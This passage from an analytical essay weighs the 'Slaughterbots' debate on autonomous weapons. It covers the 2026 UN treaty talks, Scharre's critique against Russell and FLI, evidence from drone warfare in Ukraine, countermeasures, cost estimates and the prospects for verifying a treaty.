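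According to Human Rights Watch, the text describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is, affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and restricts systems that cannot comply. Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening it. The final version no longer mentions ethics, predictability or reliability, and covers only international humanitarian law, whereas earlier drafts covered all international law.

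These cuts affect several of Hehir's arguments. Her complaint about crude software concerns reliability and predictability. Her example of the child soldier is an ethical argument, because the law might permit the killing. Humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict, so an agreement limited to it would not cover police or border guards in peacetime.

On 23 September the Future of Life Institute co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments and several international organisations. The institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes Hehir as saying that states had agreed by consensus to "a draft text" and that the clear next step was to launch treaty negotiations. Austria's foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, described the text more exactly as "elements for a future instrument". Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa,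 said that rules must also assure states that restraint will not undermine their legitimate security interests. The same worry is behind Boodhoo's question about China.

By then 76 states supported moving to negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. That was a majority of the parties, but the CCW requires consensus. At the Review Conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. The talks ran past their Friday deadline, and The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reported that negotiators were considering a non-binding deal.

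The conference ended on Saturday 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate". The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the expert group will work on it in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether the result is binding. The United States had favoured voluntary norms, while Russia had argued that existing law was enough. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. That test is looser than the one used for the figure of 76.

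Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, defended the result as a "significant step forward". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a significant achievement but admitted that the glass could look half full or half empty. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

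The Future of Life Institute condemned the outcome in *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), whose title uses "slaughterbots" for autonomous weapons in general. In it, Max Tegmark called the outcome "an empty agreement" and urged frustrated states to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard", much as Hehir had proposed in 2024. Her prediction about Russia had proved correct. But the new mandate may make it harder to move the issue out of Geneva, because governments reluctant to leave can now say they should wait for the experts to finish in 2028.

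## Where critics and supporters disagree, and what the evidence shows

Paul Scharre published his critique of the first film less than six weeks after its release. He is a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team behind the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons. In the opening, which his think tank CNAS posted on its own site, he says the film works well as propaganda but "fails miserably" as an argument for a ban. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes the four assumptions he found in it:

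- Governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defence against them exists.
- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre thought these ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful". Russell and three FLI colleagues, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark, replied in January 2018. They still found it plausible that autonomous weapons could become scalable WMD, and thought it was wishful thinking to expect an unregulated arms race to make people safer. *Autonomous drone swarms and the contested imaginaries of artificial intelligence* (Weber, 2023) quotes their complaint that even senior officials in charge of such programmes misunderstood the danger, as the remark about Skynet had shown.

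Scharre replied in February, in CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), that people can agree on what is technically feasible and still disagree about how institutions will react to it. That April, a Swiss government centre tested one technical point and concluded that a victim of the film's weapon would have very little chance of survival. Russell later told Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* (2019) that a Swiss agency had made some of the drones and that they worked. His claim goes beyond the reported result, which concerned the injuries and not whether a drone could find its victim.

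### Mass production

Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher who also runs a small drone company, estimated in *'Slaughterbots' and Other (Anticipated) Autonomous Weapons Problems* (2017) that he could make the film's drones in large numbers for about $200 each. He thought even North Korea could do it.

Governments have since bought small armed drones by the million. Ukraine aimed to buy 4.5 million first-person-view drones in 2025, according to CTC Sentinel (2025), the journal of a terrorism research centre at West Point. Pilots steer these fast quadcopters through video goggles. According to *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, President Putin said in April 2025 that Russia had produced 1.5 million drones of all kinds in a year. The same article reports that an American plan to deploy thousands of cheap drones had fallen short of expectations.

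People still fly most of these drones, unlike the ones in the film. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, says that software often takes over only for the last part of the attack. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that 10,000 drones at the front need about 10,000 operators. He therefore makes much the same scaling argument as Russell, and adds that software costs almost nothing to copy. But he expects armies to need 15 to 20 years to adopt even small swarms, mainly because military institutions change slowly.

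Armies also buy these drones for a different purpose, to fight other armies, and Choussat thinks the great powers would gain little from using them to destroy cities. He expects weaker states to be more tempted, because a swarm could threaten a whole city without spreading beyond it as a disease might, which would make it a usable deterrent. Scharre's doubt that governments would build micro-drones as WMD has therefore held up so far, but the war in Ukraine has created much of the industry that such a programme would need.

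### Countermeasures

Scharre called the film's picture of helplessness against micro-drones a "farce" and wrote that chicken wire could stop them. In 2019 he listed jamming, microwave weapons, nets, interceptor drones and ordinary bullets as defences, and said a friend had shot down what turned out to be an American drone in Iraq in 2005. He also expected investment in defences to grow with the threat.

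The figures from Ukraine support both sides. Jamming reportedly brings down more than half of first-person-view drones, though many of these losses are to friendly fire. Choussat says that 75 percent of some types never reach their targets, but also that drones cause 80 percent of the war's casualties. CTC Sentinel quotes a British think tank's figure of 60 to 70 percent, but this refers to damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. Drones can dominate despite these failures because they are cheap. If three in four fail, an army needs four drones for each one that arrives, or $2,000 at $500 apiece.

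These loss rates may not carry over to autonomous weapons. Jamming mostly works by cutting the link between drone and pilot or disrupting satellite navigation, and a fully autonomous drone has no pilot link to cut. Weaver made this point in 2017. Drones in Ukraine that pilots control through a long cable have since provided a partial test, because they are immune to radio jamming.

Physical defences have limits as well. The journalist David Hambling writes in CTC Sentinel that nets leave gaps and that troops seldom hit small drones with shotguns. He sees more promise in interceptor drones, at least against the larger Shahed type that Russia uses for long-range strikes. Ukraine was at one point stopping over 90 percent of Shaheds, but the rate fell as the barrages grew. This is some evidence for Russell's concern about scale, since a defence that copes with dozens of drones may not cope with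 thousands.

A city at peace is harder to protect from drones than a front line. Weaver pointed out that police cannot fill the air with bullets or lasers, and cannot afford million-dollar systems. In the United States, only four federal departments may bring drones down, under tight restrictions. Hundreds of unauthorised drones flew over American military sites in 2024, and nobody brought them down. In *The ungoverned sky*, a study for Australia's Lowy Institute, Paterson and Khalil (2026) find that domestic counter-drone rules do not match the threat and that effective protection needs several layers of defence. Scharre recommended layered defences in 2017, and his remedy still looks right, but it is not yet in place.

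### Terrorists' access to drones

Scharre and Russell agree on more here than their exchange suggests. Scharre accepts that nobody can keep crude, home-made autonomous weapons from terrorists, and compares them to the cars that terrorists drive into crowds. He disagrees about military-grade weapons, which he thinks governments can keep under control. Russell also thinks terrorists can't be stopped from getting small numbers of weapons, but he expects that legal mass production would let them obtain whole swarms.

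Some governments do not try to keep such weapons from armed groups. Iran has supplied drone hardware to its clients, and Hamas, Hezbollah and the Houthis all have access to Iranian drone technology. The Houthis hit airports and oil facilities in Saudi Arabia in 2022. This counts against Scharre's confidence, although a movement with a state sponsor and its own territory is very different from the anonymous killers in the film.

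Groups without such a sponsor have done much less. Islamic State's small drones in Iraq caused alarm and delayed operations but did little serious damage, partly because American forces jammed them. In 2019, a man in the United States used a drone to drop home-made bombs on his ex-girlfriend's house. Hambling is surprised that such attacks have not been more common, given that a basic attack drone costs under $500 to assemble. Paterson and Khalil report a sharp rise over five years in violent extremist plots involving drones, so attacks may become more common, although many plots fail.

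### Large coordinated attacks

In his February 2018 rejoinder, Scharre noted that one armed group had recently sent 13 home-made drones against a Russian air base in Syria, and another had attacked an oil tanker in the Red Sea with three remote-controlled boats. He predicted larger attacks, more autonomy and eventually swarms, but not attacks on a scale that would justify the term WMD. Kallenborn's rough baseline for that term, 1,000 armed drones, is about 77 times the number used in Syria.

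A state, Ukraine, carried out the most ambitious operation in CTC Sentinel's study when it attacked several Russian airbases with dozens of smuggled drones in June 2025. People piloted the drones remotely, with AI targeting as a backup. Hambling thinks a similar operation would be "highly ambitious" for extremists, though they could obtain everything it required. He adds that, in principle, autonomy would let one person launch dozens of drones without any skilled pilots. The evidence up to mid-2025 was consistent with Scharre's forecast, but autonomy would remove the shortage of pilots, among other things.

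Choussat thinks the technology for indiscriminate mass killing with drones exists or very nearly does, even though armies still need drone pilots. Armies need them largely because a drone in war has to tell friend from enemy, see through camouflage and find the weak points of armoured vehicles. Someone who wanted to kill civilians at random could ignore nearly all of this, and would therefore need less advanced software than lawful combat requires.

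Choussat's weapon differs from the film's, which kills chosen people and spares the rest. He concedes that someone would still have to improve the navigation and fit everything into a small, efficient machine. Weapons programmes often struggle with this kind of integration, though the claim of "no new technology" may be accurate.

Readers on the forum LessWrong, where the essay appears as *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology*, mostly questioned who would use such a weapon. One said that terrorists do not need thousands of autonomous drones when much simpler means are available, citing the Boston Marathon bombing. Another thought a fleet this large would require so much visible production that a weak state was more likely to build it than a lone attacker or an insurgent group. A third doubted that random slaughter would help terrorists who wanted concessions, since it gives the other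 side no reason to bargain.

These replies weaken the case that terrorists will soon use drones as weapons of mass destruction, but they don't apply well to a state that wants such weapons as a deterrent or a group that wants no concessions. Scharre now worries more about AI-designed biological weapons than about swarms, which he told 80,000 Hours are "not really the scary stuff".

### The price of half a city

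The executive in the film says a $25 million order could kill half a city, but he does not say how large the city is. For a city of a million people, that would cost $50 per victim, about a tenth of the price of a small attack drone in Ukraine.

| Assumed cost of each drone | One drone per victim, no losses | Three in four drones lost |
|---|---|---|
| $50 (the film's price) | $25 million | $100 million |
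| $200 (Weaver's 2017 estimate) | $100 million | $400 million |
| $500 (small attack drone in Ukraine) | $250 million | $1 billion |

*Cost of killing 500,000 people, if every drone that arrives kills one person.*

The executive's price is therefore too low for a large city at current costs. But for a city of 100,000 people, $25 million would come to $500 per victim, which matches the Ukrainian price if no drone fails.

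Ukraine's drones are larger than the film's and carry enough explosive to damage vehicles, so a smaller weapon might cost less. But they rely on human pilots, and the hardware for autonomy would add to the price. Choussat says a module for the last stage of an attack costs about $500 by itself. The 75 percent loss rate comes from a battlefield full of jammers, and an unprepared city might stop far fewer drones.

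A higher price would not put the weapon out of everyone's reach. A billion dollars would be far too much for nearly any terrorist group, but it would buy only about 110 American M1A2 tanks at Breaking Defense's figure of $9 million each. At that price, the film is wrong to suggest that almost anyone could afford a swarm, but Russell's claim that swarms would be cheap compared with other ways of destroying a city still holds.

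### Whether slaughterbots are already here

When FLI said in 2021 that slaughterbots had appeared on the battlefield, it meant autonomous weapons in general. The best-known possible case is the use of the Kargu-2 in Libya in 2020, but Weber writes that nobody confirmed the UN report's account of it.

In 2023 the Ukrainian manufacturer Saker said that its Scout drone had carried out autonomous attacks on a small scale, as Foreign Affairs' *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* reports. Weber treats this as official confirmation. But a company has an interest in advertising what its product can do, so the announcement is weaker evidence than an account from the army that used the drone or from an independent investigator.

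Scharre took Saker's claim seriously. At the end of his February 2024 essay, which CNAS (2024) posted, he says the drone's deployment shows that the window to regulate autonomous weapons "is closing fast". Russell ended the 2017 film with almost the same words.

Much of the other evidence concerns what weapons could do. An army can own a system listed in FLI's Autonomous Weapons Watch database and still have a person choose every target. Many drones in Ukraine can lock on to a target and follow it after losing contact with the pilot, but they are not autonomous weapons when used that way, because the pilot has already selected the target. Mind Matters uses the heading "Killer AI Is Already Here" for a passage that shows only that engineers could build the film's drones, given enough time.

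Slaughterbots in FLI's wider sense probably exist as products, and armies may have used a few of them. The term originally meant a palm-sized drone that recognises one chosen person and kills them, and neither the Libyan case nor Saker's drone fits that meaning. The Kargu is too large, and Saker described a battlefield weapon, not one that finds individuals by face.

### What a treaty would cover and stop

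Scharre doubted in 2017 that a ban would apply to the weapons in the film. The campaign had objected to weapons that could not tell civilians from soldiers, but he pointed out that the film's drones are "actually fairly discriminate". FLI's later proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people would cover these drones.

He also doubts that a ban would stop terrorists from making crude weapons, and Russell largely agrees. Russell told Breaking Defense that a treaty would instead stop companies and governments from openly producing swarms, and that inspectors like those who enforce the ban on chemical weapons could look for secret factories. Such a treaty would do more to prevent the destruction of half a city, which would take hundreds of thousands of drones, than to prevent the film's attack on Congress, which would take only hundreds because Congress has 535 members.

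Inspectors would have a harder job than chemical weapons inspectors do. Choussat notes that drones are simple, use common parts and have many civilian and ordinary military uses, which leaves no clear point to intervene. Every proposal would allow a factory to make a million piloted drones a year, and different software could make those drones autonomous. Russell's plan to separate the firing circuit from the onboard computer would address this, but only if states let inspectors examine their weapons.

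Russell and his co-writers replied that Scharre's pessimism about bans was "inconsistent with the historical record". Scharre and Lamberth (2022) studied past attempts at arms control and found both successes and failures. They argue that the outcome depends on how horrible a weapon seems compared with its military value, and on whether political conditions make an agreement feasible. Drones that hunt people seem horrible enough to ban, but the war in Ukraine has made small attack drones much more valuable to armies.

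Scharre still calls a total ban "not realistic" because no major military power supports one. But he told 80,000 Hours that a ban on autonomous weapons that target people is worth exploring, a position close to FLI's main demand. He says that armies need these weapons less than autonomous weapons that attack radars or ships, and that people find them more repellent. He also argues that because "you can't stop being a person", soldiers can't escape being targets of such weapons, whereas they can climb out of a tank and run away from a weapon that targets tanks.

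He sees two obstacles even to this narrower ban. Jamming in Ukraine gives armies a reason to want drones that can find soldiers without a pilot. The campaign also draws on the landmine and cluster munition bans that followed the Cold War, but governments have viewed landmines quite differently since Russia's invasion. Anyone who asked Ukraine to give up a useful weapon would need a very strong case.

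*The Economist* was more sceptical still in December 2017. It expected slaughterbots to become feasible and doubted that arms control could prevent them, quoting a remark about the first nuclear explosion, that the only secret worth keeping was out: "the damn things work". Yet few countries have built nuclear weapons since that explosion. One reply on LessWrong attributes the slow spread partly to the materials and heavy industry they require. Small drones require neither, so a treaty would have to limit their spread through agreement and inspection, without the scarcity that helped to limit nuclear weapons.
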